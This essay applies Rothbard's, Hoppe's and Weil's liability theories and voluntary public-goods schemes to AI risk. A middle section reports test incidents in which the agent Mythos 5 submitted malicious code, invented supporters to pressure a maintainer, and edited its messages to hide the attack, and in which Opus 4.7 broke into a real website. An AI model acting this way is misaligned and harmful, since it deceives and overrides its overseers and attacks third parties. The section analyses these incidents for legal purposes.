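Writers about AI in *Mises Wire* have worried less about a company losing control of it than about governments gaining control. *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule* predicts that machines will soon be able to redesign their own software, and that the state might then take the technology for itself. The essay argues that AI could be one of the greatest liberating tools in history if it stays with many competing firms and communities, but could become the most efficient instrument of tyranny if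 the state controls it. It reproduces a list, which it attributes to Robert Higgs, of genocides, famines and bombings that states have carried out and anarchists have not.

In the short piece *AI*, Mawhorter denies that AI is an existential threat. He considers it a tool that people can use for good or ill. If he is right, libertarians can treat AI as they treat rifles, punishing people who misuse it and leaving other owners alone.

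The list of state crimes gives people good reason to distrust any authority strong enough to stop every AI company, which could keep the best systems for itself. But those crimes are not evidence that a private company can control a machine more capable than its engineers. Spreading the technology among many owners could also increase the danger of an accident. If ten companies each took an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 per cent.

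Mises Wire's 2023 essay *Can Government Regulate Artificial Super Intelligence?* argues that a system far more intelligent than humans would keep getting smarter and that governments could not control it. The essay predicts that states will collapse before such a system arrives. But if governments could not control it, its builders probably could not either. It would then be like the projectile that nobody can aim, which Block and Block would not let anyone own.

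A Kantian could support rules for AI without deciding whether the company has attacked anyone. Kant argued that disputes about justice need a public judge, and his argument applies to disputes about risk too, because the principle that each person's freedom must coexist with everyone else's does not specify an acceptable level of risk, such as one in a million. If the company or its neighbours chose the level, one side would be imposing its judgement on the other. A public authority can set one standard for every developer, much as it sets a speed limit, and enforce it before anyone is hurt. The law would then be settling how far the company's rights extend rather than overriding them, so this would not be a catastrophe exception. But the authority might choose a standard that is far too lax, and Kant would not allow citizens to resist it.

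## What liability could absolutists accept for AI harm?

If building a risky AI system is not aggression, Rothbard's followers have no right to stop the company that builds it until the system invades someone's person or property. The victim can then sue. Soares wanted companies to pay for a danger in advance, but Rothbard would make people pay only for harm they had provably caused.

Rothbard set out the rules for such lawsuits in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*. He wrote about smoke and noise, but he meant the rules to cover every kind of wrong.

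### Rothbard's courtroom

Rothbard wants to fold criminal law into tort law, under which an injured person sues whoever injured him. He would have no public prosecutors, because he does not think "society" can be a victim. Only the victim or the victim's heirs may sue, and they may forgive the wrong or take money to drop the case. The plaintiff has to satisfy strict rules, and Rothbard gives a reason for each:

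- The defendant must have physically invaded the plaintiff's body or property. Rothbard finds "harm" too vague a test, because a man who wins another man's sweetheart harms him, and so does the inventor of a better razor blade. People own their things, not the price that others will pay for them.
- Liability is strict, so care and good intentions are no defence. If Smith shoots at an attacker and hits Brown, a bystander, Smith must compensate Brown. Courts usually ask whether Smith behaved as a reasonable man would, which Rothbard thinks is a vague question that leaves victims unpaid.
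- The plaintiff must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, even if only money is at stake. A court that makes an innocent person pay commits aggression itself, so Rothbard would rather let some aggressors go.
- Statistics cannot prove causation. Smokers get more lung cancer than other people, but many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do, so the correlation does not establish what caused a particular tumour.
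- Nobody pays for another person's wrong. This rules out vicarious liability, under which an employer must pay for harm that employees do at work. Rothbard argues that only individuals act, never corporations, and that courts pursue employers because employers have more money.
- Once the plaintiff has proved an invasion, the court may order the defendant to stop. A farmer may love his orchard far more than its market value, so a railway that damages it with smoke cannot simply pay that value and carry on.

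Strict liability favours plaintiffs, but they would still have to prove who caused the harm. A careful engineer would have to pay for a break-in that his system provably committed, but a reckless one would owe nothing if several other systems could have done it. The economist Bryan Caplan complains on his blog, Bet On It, that if a million people pollute, nobody can prove which of them caused a particular injury, so they can all pollute with impunity. Software agents could create the same problem. Suppose thousands of people own agents that each send a few requests to a hospital's website, which crashes under the combined load. Rothbard would divide the damages among the owners, but the hospital would have to prove each owner's share beyond reasonable doubt.

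Rothbard admits that under these rules people who sue over air pollution "generally will be able to accomplish very little." He accepts this because he regards proof of causation as a basic principle of civilized law. Victims of AI may find causation easier to prove than victims of smog do, since developers often keep a full record of what an agent did. But the victims have to get that record from the developer.

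### Paying once or twice

A plaintiff who wins is entitled to restitution. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard complains that modern states make a criminal pay a "debt to society" by locking him up at the expense of taxpayers, including his victim. He thinks the criminal owes the debt to the victim alone. He would also make the criminal pay the victim the same amount again, because a thief who only returns the money has lost nothing of his own. Rothbard treats this total as a maximum, so the victim may settle for less.

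Randy Barnett, whose account of overt acts Rothbard adopted, rejects the second payment. *Restitution: A New Paradigm of Criminal Justice*, his 1977 essay, defends pure restitution, which only compensates the victim for the loss, over punitive restitution, which is meant to make the offender suffer. Like Rothbard, Barnett would make an offender who cannot pay work off the debt, under supervision if he is untrustworthy.

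If a man deliberately breaks into a company's computers and the repairs cost $20,000, he owes $20,000 on Barnett's view and $40,000 on Rothbard's. The two would probably agree about accidents. Rothbard expected the law to treat someone who hit another person by mistake much more leniently than an attacker, and he noted that courts award punitive damages for intentional wrongs rather than accidents. An engineer whose system broke into the computers by mistake would therefore owe about $20,000 on either view. If victims could prove only one such break-in in ten, engineers would pay for a tenth of the damage.

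The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a close associate of Rothbard, objected to strict liability. In *Property, Causality, and Liability* (2004), he argued that people are liable for a physical invasion only if they caused it intentionally or negligently. Suppose a driver has the first seizure of his life and his car smashes a fence. He would have to pay under Rothbard's rule but not under Hoppe's. Hoppe's rule fits the idea that aggression is something a person does, since having a seizure is not an action. But somebody has to pay for the fence, and Rothbard's rule spares its owner, who played no part in the crash.

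The disagreement matters for AI because advanced systems often surprise the people who build them, so a victim would struggle to show that the engineers should have foreseen a particular accident. Hoppe's rule would also bring back the question of what a reasonable person would have done, which Rothbard wanted to keep out of court.

### Dynamite, tigers and a trillion dollars

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also defends strict liability, but on grounds of deterrence rather than self-ownership. He wants AI developers to bear the cost of the dangers they create so that they take more care. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that American law generally makes victims prove negligence. The law already drops this requirement for activities classed as abnormally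 dangerous. Weil's examples, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, are a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Both must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution, and he would treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

Weil expects most of the harm from AI to come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, so strict liability alone would not be enough. If a company with $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims receive five cents for each dollar they lost, and if a disaster kills everyone, no one is left to bring a claim. The company also has no financial reason to care whether it causes $1 trillion or $2 trillion of damage, since it goes bankrupt either way.

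Weil answers both objections by collecting the money early. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked but did not cause. Suppose an accident does $5 million of damage, and there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would turn into a $1 trillion disaster. The extra damages are

0.001 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $1,000,000,000,

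so the developer pays $1.005 billion in all. A large company could pay that and would try hard to avoid paying it twice. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A small company could then not escape its debts by going bankrupt.

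The sum depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. If the chance of disaster were only 1 in 10,000, the extra damages would fall to $100 million. A jury would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures. The calculation also assumes that every gamble leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the court would have to award $10 billion each time for developers to face the full expected cost.

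Weil also warns that developers might work on preventing the small accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A developer that lost customers' records through a typing error would not owe them, but one whose system had deceived its operators to finish a task might. This improves the incentive, but it does nothing about a system whose first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

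Other lawyers who take these dangers seriously give lawsuits a smaller part. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers put other people at risk. Rothbard would also have chosen courts over regulators, since he considered every safety regulation a form of aggression. But he could accept only some of what Weil wants the courts to do:

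| Part of the plan | Does it survive Rothbard's rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for AI accidents | Yes | He applies strict liability to every physical invasion, not only to dangerous activities |
| Compensation for actual damage | Yes | The victim must prove the cause beyond reasonable doubt |
| Punitive damages for a disaster that never happened | No | Nobody has suffered the invasion that the money is for |
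| Compulsory insurance | No | It forces people to buy something before they have invaded anyone |
| Company liability for its staff | No | Only the people who did or ordered the wrong are liable |

Rothbard's objection to the punitive damages is also about who receives them. In the example, the plaintiff who suffered $5 million of damage would collect $1 billion for a danger that millions of other people also faced. If that danger wronged anyone, it wronged all of them, and Rothbard would not let one victim collect on behalf of others who had not agreed to join the suit. He rejects most class actions for the same reason. An absolutist who thinks imposing a serious risk is itself aggression could accept damages for it, but would have to divide them among everyone at risk.

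Without Weil's additions, an absolutist has much weaker answers to the two objections. In *Power and Market*, Rothbard called limited liability for torts an illegitimate privilege, which suggests that a company's owners should pay personally. But he also rejected vicarious liability, so shareholders who had no part in the wrong would owe nothing, and only the engineers and the managers who gave the orders would be liable. A manager with $50 million could cover 0.005 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, and working off the rest would take him millions of years. Rothbard might reply that courts exist to settle what people owe each other, not to produce the right amount of caution. That reply is consistent, but it would do little to reassure people who are worried about surviving.

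The injunction is more useful because, unlike a fine, it works against a developer who is rich enough not to care or too poor to pay. If an AI system breaks into someone's computers and the victim proves it, Rothbard's court can order the people responsible to stop, however profitable the system is. The order would probably cover only the conduct that led to the break-in, though, so the company could continue its other research. The court also couldn't issue it until after a first accident, which someone would have to survive.

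### The patch that a maintainer refused

In July 2026 an AI agent attacked people nobody had told it to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had given several AI systems a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had also given them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a Claude model made by Anthropic, took 17 of those actions.

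In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent real people files and messages meant to get them or their AI tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the submission, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

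Under Rothbard's rules, the agent cannot be the defendant in a lawsuit, because it owns nothing with which to pay. Rothbard's essay offers two comparisons for deciding whether its owner is liable instead. If the agent is like an employee, the owner owes nothing, because each wrongdoer answers for himself. If it is like a dog, the owner must pay, because Rothbard says in a note that owners of domesticated animals are responsible for what the animals do. The dog is the better comparison, because Rothbard excuses the employer on the grounds that the employee is a separate person who can be held to account, which is not true of a machine without property or legal standing. Anyone who thinks that an AI system is a person who owns itself would have to reconsider both the comparison and whether a company may own the system.

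The dog comparison doesn't settle whether Anthropic or AISI counts as the owner. Anthropic made Mythos 5, but AISI ran it and lifted restrictions on it. Rothbard would probably look to AISI first, since he holds drivers, not car manufacturers, liable for exhaust fumes. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people. In some runs it had also set up the task incorrectly, which led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. Because Rothbard thinks only individuals act, the maintainer would have to sue the staff who set up the test and any managers who told them to set it up that way.

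AISI's staff could answer that they relied on Anthropic to train a model that would not do such things. Later experiments give them some support. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation and edited the model's working notes to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A clearer instruction from AISI would therefore have helped a great deal but might not have been enough.

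Under Rothbard's rules, this does not excuse AISI's staff, because strict liability applies however reasonable their trust was. But they may have a claim of their own. Rothbard revives an old rule called privity, under which the buyer of a faulty product may sue only the seller. The maintainer had no contract with Anthropic, so he would sue the testers, and AISI could then sue Anthropic if Anthropic had promised a safer model in their agreement. Anthropic may have promised very little, since the agreement let AISI switch off its filters.

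Hoppe would ask whether the testers were negligent. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. A judge who followed Hoppe might well find AISI negligent, so AISI could be liable under both theories.

The maintainer would find it harder to show that anyone invaded his property. He had invited the public to propose changes to his code, and he rejected this one. The invented supporters were a lie, but Rothbard counts lying as a crime only if it breaks a contract to transfer property. GitHub, the company that hosts the project, has a better case because the agent used its computers in ways that its terms forbid. But Rothbard might excuse unwanted data, as he excuses radio waves, unless it interfered with GitHub's use of its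 computers.

Under Rothbard's theory, a failed attack can still be a wrong. He adopts Barnett's argument that most attempted crimes include a smaller crime that succeeded, as when a burglar who steals nothing has still trespassed. An attempt may also frighten the victim, which Rothbard counts as assault if the victim expects an immediate physical attack. A maintainer reading suspicious code at his desk does not expect one. But submitting the code is an overt act, so the maintainer is entitled to defend himself while the attack is going on, such as by blocking the agent's accounts or having someone cut its connection.

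So the restitution would be small or nothing. If the maintainer spent ten hours on the false submission and values his time at $50 an hour, Barnett's principle suggests $500. Rothbard might award nothing, since the lost hours came from deception and not from a physical invasion. Weil's plan is meant to make this kind of warning expensive for the developer, but under it the developer might also pay nothing. American courts usually award punitive damages only to someone who has proved an injury, so they would usually award none for a near miss that hurts nobody.

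Other tests in 2026 did end in break-ins. In one, Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model found the real site and broke into it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the test was connected to the internet only because of a set-up mistake. The model had been told there was no connection. Neither the mistake nor the false information given to the model would be a defence under strict liability. The website's owner could use the test records to prove an invasion and recover the repair costs from whoever had left the connection open.

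### Lawsuits and bills

The Record reports that such incidents have raised questions about liability, but the best-known private suits against AI companies concern chatbot output and copyright. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge let her product liability claims go ahead in May 2025, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued its maker OpenAI in August 2025. Also in 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

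Rothbard's rules would defeat most of these claims. He did not regard words as invasions, and he would not even punish a man who urged a crowd to burn and loot, because each listener is free to refuse. That reasoning is much less convincing when the listener is a distressed child. A paying customer might still sue for breach of contract if the company had promised a safe product. Libertarians who reject patents, such as Kinsella, also reject copyright, so the authors' claims would fail under their rules. An absolutist court would therefore dismiss some of the largest claims AI companies have faced, but would hear a small one over a hacked website.

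Weil has influenced the debate somewhat but has not yet won the law he wants. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using their systems, but it did not pass. Harvard College (2026) announced that he would present the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in a February 2026 talk, and noted that he regularly advises legislators. In Europe, the European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw a proposed directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had caused the harm. Rothbard would have welcomed the withdrawal, since he wanted the victim to prove every causal link.

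American states have mostly chosen other methods. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI that focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Rothbard rejected all legislation, but his rule about dogs has the same effect.

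*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one of several approaches Congress is considering, a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, a company is normally liable only if it was careless, which is closer to Hoppe's position than to Rothbard's or Weil's.

The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, comes closer to strict liability. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Rothbard would agree that lack of intent is no excuse. But he would object that the bill holds companies responsible instead of individuals, and he would reject its other provisions, which create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The bill would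 also change whom a victim can sue. If an agent like Mythos 5 damaged a software project during someone else's test, the maintainer could presumably sue the developer directly, whereas Rothbard would have him sue the people who ran the test.

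## How could protection be organised and paid for without taxes?

A lawsuit starts after somebody has suffered harm. Preventing the harm costs money beforehand, and governments normally raise that money through taxes, which Rothbard's school considers theft. In February 2011, bloggers debated whether this objection still holds when the tax would pay to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth.

### Taxing people to stop an asteroid

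Sasha Volokh started the argument with a post at The Volokh Conspiracy. He held that a tax could be justified if it prevented worse rights violations. Since an asteroid violates nobody's rights, he doubted that a tax to deflect one would be morally legitimate, although he thought the American Constitution allowed it. He made an exception if news of the asteroid would set off looting, because the tax might then prevent more rights violations than it caused. But if the public never heard about the asteroid, nobody would loot, and the government would lose that justification.

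Bryan Caplan once raised the asteroid case with Volokh as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an attempt to refute a view by showing that it has absurd consequences. Volokh answered that this does not work "against someone who's willing to be absurd", though he admitted he was uncomfortable and open to persuasion.

The economist Brad DeLong wrote four of the nine posts in TaxProf Blog's list of the exchange, including one titled "Empirical Proof that America's Libertarians Are Completely Insane". He misread Volokh as saying that it would be immoral to warn people about the asteroid because the warning would cause looting. Volokh's post actually gives looting as a reason for the tax. His exception is still odd, because it gives a government that wants the money a reason to spread panic.

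John Q (2011), in *The Onion meets Poe’s Law*, joked that libertarians would soon deny that asteroids exist. In a comment below the post, Chris Bertram, whose review of Ripstein appeared earlier, reports that Volokh also treated starvation as a natural cause of death, which the government may relieve only for indirect reasons such as making law enforcement cheaper. Bertram's comment is more damaging than the joke because people starve far more often than asteroids strike.

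Ilya Somin, a law professor who wrote for the same blog as Volokh, published two replies. In the second, he complained that DeLong had misrepresented him. Somin's own libertarianism does not rule out the tax. In a 2012 passage that appears in Bet On It's *Somin on Extremer Extremists*, he says that many more extreme libertarians believe in absolute property rights and that he does not.

Robert Murphy, an economist of Rothbard's school, rejects even the taxes Volokh accepts, but he defended Volokh in the Mises Institute's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*. He asks DeLong to imagine Martians who will blow up the Earth unless humans torture 1,000 infants to death. Anyone who hesitates is also putting a principle above human survival, so Murphy thinks it unfair to call Volokh insane for hesitating. This is a fair reply to the insult, but it does not show that the tax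 is wrong. Someone who thinks more serious rights are harder to outweigh can refuse to torture infants and still collect a few dollars from each taxpayer.

Unlike an asteroid, an AI is made by someone. If a company's system killed people, the killings would violate their rights, so Volokh's rule could allow taxes to prevent them, just as it allows taxes for police before any particular burglary. Rothbard's followers reject taxes even for police, so they could not use this argument to fund protection from AI.

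AI developers, unlike asteroids, also react to what other people do. They can be bribed or boycotted, but they can respond by hiding their work or speeding it up. If donors paid companies to stop building dangerous systems, other companies might threaten to build them in order to collect. Restraint on AI can fail if one capable developer carries on, whereas a single successful mission would save everyone from an asteroid even if many people refused to help.

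### Why people wait for others to pay

Economists call protection of this kind a public good, because it covers everyone in a group whether or not they have paid. Friedman illustrates the problem with the example of a dam that would save a valley of farmers from floods. A farmer who refuses to pay is just as safe if his neighbours build the dam without him, and if they don't, his money alone would not have built it. Paying makes sense for him only if the dam's value to him, multiplied by the chance that his share decides whether it is built, exceeds that share. In a large valley that chance is tiny, so the farmers may never build a dam that is worth far more to them than it costs.

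Kinsella (2026) is impatient with such cases and asks, in *Libertarian Answer Man Space Aliens Steal Sun*, whether food would appear in a lifeboat if the people in it were socialists. He is right that force creates nothing, and no tax can deflect an asteroid if nobody knows how. But Friedman's farmers want the dam and can afford it. They lack only a reason for each of them to pay, which a tax would provide.

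Taxes have their own faults. Friedman points out that a government has no market test of a dam's value and often builds dams that cost more than they are worth. An Econlib article similarly argues that some military spending may provoke enemies and leave people less safe. For most people, these faults are reasons to compare taxes with the alternatives. An absolutist must reject taxes even if they work better, so he has a greater need to find an alternative that works.

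### Contracts that pay people to sign

Farmers who want a dam to prevent floods could sign a contract under which each pays his share only if all the others sign. Each farmer then knows that if he refuses, he will get no dam. Friedman argues that this arrangement has a flaw. Rice growers may welcome an occasional flood, so the organizer has to leave them out, and other farmers can then pretend to grow rice to avoid paying. If the organizer leaves out everyone who claims to grow rice, he may not raise enough money, but if he includes even one real rice grower, the contract fails.

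In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson concluded that no decentralized system of prices could provide the right amount of a public good, because people gain by hiding how much they want it. David Hume had argued in the 18th century that a thousand people could never agree on a shared project, because each would try to leave the burden to the rest. Tabarrok (2017), in *Making Markets Work Better*, quotes Hume and replies that a large class of public goods can be provided without the state.

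Alexander Tabarrok's solution is the "dominant assurance contract", which he introduced in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). An entrepreneur promises to provide the good if enough people sign. If too few do, he returns their money and adds a bonus. Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes an example in which the good is worth $100 to each of ten people and costs $800, so each could pay $80. Suppose the entrepreneur needs all ten signatures and offers a bonus of $5. Your gain is then:

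| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You sign | $100 − $80 = $20 | $5 |
| You refuse | $0 | $0 |

You do better by signing, no matter what the others do. So does everyone else, and if all ten sign, the entrepreneur doesn't have to pay the bonus. He could charge $85 each and keep $50 as profit.

The contract in the example works because all ten people must sign it. If nine signatures were enough, you might hope to be the tenth person, who gets the good without paying. But requiring everyone to sign also lets a single refusal ruin the contract. Friedman observes that one secret supporter of a foreign power could block a contract to defend the United States.

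The contracts have done well in small trials, but nobody has used them to finance the defence of a country. According to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), they worked in laboratory experiments that Tabarrok ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* describes further laboratory tests and one field pilot, which used assurance contracts to raise money for farmers who changed how they managed their land.

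A large number of beneficiaries may itself be a problem. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* (2023) calculates that the entrepreneur's profit grows with the square root of the number of people who benefit, whereas Tabarrok had expected it to grow in proportion under the same assumptions. With a hundred times as many people, the profit would be only ten times as large. The cause is uncertainty about how much each person values the good, which makes it hard to find many people who value it above some minimum. This uncertainty should matter less for an approaching asteroid, since almost everyone wants to survive it, but it matters a great deal for AI. A sick man who hopes that AI will find him a cure might pay to prevent a halt to its development.

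Tabarrok has not relied on his own invention to defend against asteroids. Carter's *Public goods and asteroid defense* presents a teaching video in which Tabarrok uses asteroid defence as his example of a good that challenges markets. The Mises Institute's *Keep Your Laws Off My Asteroid!* criticises him for wanting the government to provide it.

### A prize and a telescope

That essay offers no plan beyond the suggestion that private resources would come together "one way or another". Justin Raimondo, in the Mises Institute's *Goverment and the Killer Asteroid* (1998), argues that a government that cannot stop street muggings will not stop an asteroid, but he does not explain who would.

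In his essay, Murphy imagines people each pledging $100 to whichever company averts the danger. The company would be paid only if 95 per cent of a named list of astronomers and physicists agreed that it had succeeded. If 100 million people signed, the prize would be $10 billion. Investors would study the rival proposals and back the ones most likely to win, so no official would have to choose between them.

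With the prize, people pay only for success. But since Murphy's pledge does not depend on how many others sign, each person can still leave the paying to everyone else. Murphy expects the organizers to publish the names of those who have pledged, and other people to shun anyone who could afford $100 and refused. Friedman used tips to estimate how much money such feelings could raise. Around 1970 Americans gave about $2 billion a year in tips, between a twentieth and a tenth of the $20 billion to $40 billion he estimated a minimal national defence would cost.

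The plan also suits asteroids better than AI. Astronomers can confirm that an asteroid has missed the Earth, but no panel could certify that the danger from AI was over, because somebody might build a more dangerous system the following year. Even for asteroids, the winning company would own a device that might also be able to steer one towards the Earth. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* is about that danger.

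A charity has already tried to fund part of an asteroid defence through donations. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, an American charity, announced a $450 million space telescope called Sentinel. According to SpaceNews, it planned to raise the money from gifts. Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt* explains that Sentinel was meant to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects more than 140 metres across. NASA had agreed to help with communications and analysis but withdrew in 2015 because the foundation had not started to develop the telescope. A B612 spokeswoman said that fundraising was hard and taking longer than planned, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*. The foundation gave up Sentinel in 2017.

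Governments have done better. They have managed the threat from asteroids, the catastrophe libertarians most often discuss, fairly well. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a publicly funded spacecraft into an asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies threats to humanity's survival, wrote that no other such threat is "as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets."

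The philosopher Joel Marks gave money to B612 and calls its founders heroes, but he thinks it a "colossal failure of government" that anyone had to rely on them. Marks (2015) worries in *Heaven Can't Wait* that a charity will choose a danger it can afford to tackle. B612's Sentinel telescope was to look for asteroids, not for comets from the outer solar system. Such a comet might give only nine months' warning, and a mission to deflect it would take two to four years to launch. A group that needs donations for asteroids has little reason to tell people that comets may be worse. In a footnote, Marks concedes that governments may have the same bias.

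### Insurers with a reason to prevent losses

An insurer gains by preventing damage it would otherwise have to pay for. In 1970 the libertarian writers Morris and Linda Tannehill suggested that insurance companies could cover people against foreign attack and pay for an army out of what they saved on claims. Friedman thinks such a company would go bankrupt, because it would have to charge more than the remaining risk justified in order to pay for the army. A rival with no army could charge less, and its customers would be just as safe.

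Insurers protected London from fire for well over a century, a better record than that of any other voluntary method described here, but they eventually asked for taxes to fund the work. They ran fire brigades from the late 17th century and merged most of them into a single service in 1833. The service also had to fight fires in uninsured buildings, because the flames could spread to insured ones. After a huge fire in Tooley Street in 1861, the insurers told the government that they would not go on bearing the cost, and a public brigade took over in 1866.

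Extinction is harder to insure against than fire because, as Sullivan (2011) points out in *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, insurers prefer small, frequent losses that average out and avoid disasters that strike many customers at once. He also asks who would make or receive the payments after the end of the world. The same difficulty led Soares to demand payment in advance. Insurers could still help with smaller AI accidents, for example by refusing to cover a hospital that gave an untested agent access to its records.

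### Defence associations and the company that never joined

Rothbard wanted to replace the state with defence associations, private companies that would provide all protection, including police and courts, to voluntary subscribers. In *For a New Liberty* (1973), he imagines that Smith's association accuses Jones, a member of another association, of theft. Each association takes the case to its own court. If the courts disagree, a third court that the associations agreed on in advance hears an appeal, and a verdict that two courts share is final. Rothbard expects associations to keep to such agreements because fighting is expensive and drives customers away.

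In *The Myth of National Defense*, a collection he edited, Hoppe gives insurers the main role in protection. He argues that an insurer that has to pay for its clients' losses will try to prevent them, and will not cover clients who provoke attacks. Clients would have to accept rules of conduct to get insurance. For example, an AI company might have to let inspectors in.

National defence is the hardest job for such associations. Hummel notes that economists argue about whether many other things are public goods but always come back to defence. Friedman dismisses the hope that free communities could fight off an invader village by village, because an invader with nuclear weapons could destroy one village and wait for the rest to give in. He hopes instead that local associations might grow up over fifty or a hundred years for some other purpose, such as paying the state to leave their members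 untaxed, and then join together to take over defence. If no voluntary method worked, he would put up with a tax-funded army, though he would consider it a gang of bandits that kept worse bandits away. An article at Econlib praises his frankness about the weak point in his position, but an absolutist cannot accept a tax-funded army.

Suppose most people belong to associations whose rules forbid training the most capable AI systems, and one company has never joined. The rules bind only those who agreed to them, so the company breaks no promise by training such a system. Members may refuse to buy from it, work for it or lend it money. Power companies may refuse to connect its data centre. Chipmakers may refuse to sell to it, and may require their customers not to resell.

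Refusing to supply chips could be very effective. For years the Dutch company ASML has been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If it sold them only to chipmakers that accepted the associations' rules, and those chipmakers required the same of their own customers, contracts alone could keep new chips from most developers. An absolutist could approve of every step. But a supplier that turns away a rich customer loses the money itself, while everyone gets the protection, so the public-goods problem returns. It was the Dutch government, under American pressure, that stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China. A refusal would also do nothing about chips that a developer already has.

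Under Rothbard's theory, the associations may not use force before an overt act, such as the hacking of members' computers. Until then, the company may train whatever it likes on its own land.

### Would a strong association be a state?

Nozick argued that defence associations could turn into a state without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, divides the process into three stages:

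1. People who have no state pay associations to protect them.
2. In each area, one association defeats its rivals, or the associations form a federation.
3. The dominant association stops outsiders from enforcing their rights against its clients by methods that it considers unreliable. It compensates them by offering its own protection, at a reduced price if necessary.

At the end, a single body protects nearly everyone in the area and decides which methods of enforcement are acceptable. Nozick calls this a minimal state. The third stage relies on the compensation principle he applied to the driver with epilepsy.

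Warren asks whether each stage *could* happen without violating rights and whether it *would*. He thinks the first two stages could but probably would not, because specialized firms might keep competing, as private security companies do now. He also quotes the anarchist Roy Childs, who complained that calling a federation of associations a monopoly is like saying that the world's farmers have a monopoly on food.

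Warren thinks the third stage fails both tests. Nozick lets the association forbid a method merely because too little is known about it. The association compensates the outsider with protection he may not want, and the offer counts as compensation even if he turns it down. Nobody can say what a fair price is for something the outsider never agreed to sell. The discount also rewards people for staying outside, so clients who pay the full price may leave. Eric Mack, who largely agrees with Nozick, thinks the same principles even permit taxation, but Warren finds that position no easier to defend.

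Warren's own theory offers only limited help against dangerous AI. He imagines a Professor Evil who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. In a footnote, he says that people may kill a mad scientist to save the world, but may not torture an innocent child because Martian blackmailers demand it. He thinks ordinary self-defence covers much of what people want from a catastrophe exception, because starting an aggressive action gives others the right to stop it. But he concedes in another footnote that this would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. An AI company is more like a reckless experimenter than like Professor Evil if it takes a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the hope of making a useful product.

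An association strong enough to stop every AI developer might or might not be a state, depending on how it treats developers who have attacked nobody. In 1969 Childs challenged the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended a minimal state. He argued that if her government shuts down a peaceful competitor, it uses force first, and if it tolerates competitors, it is not a government. The association faces the same choice. If it relies on boycotts and uses force only against attackers, it is not a state, however large it grows, but a company with its own chips and power supply can keep developing AI. If it closes that company's data centre before the company has attacked anyone, it must also defeat any other association the company hires for protection. Warren defines a state as an organization that claims and exercises a monopoly on central uses of force over a broad area. An association that treated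 every developer on Earth this way would come close to being a state, at least where AI is concerned, and over a larger area than any government rules today.

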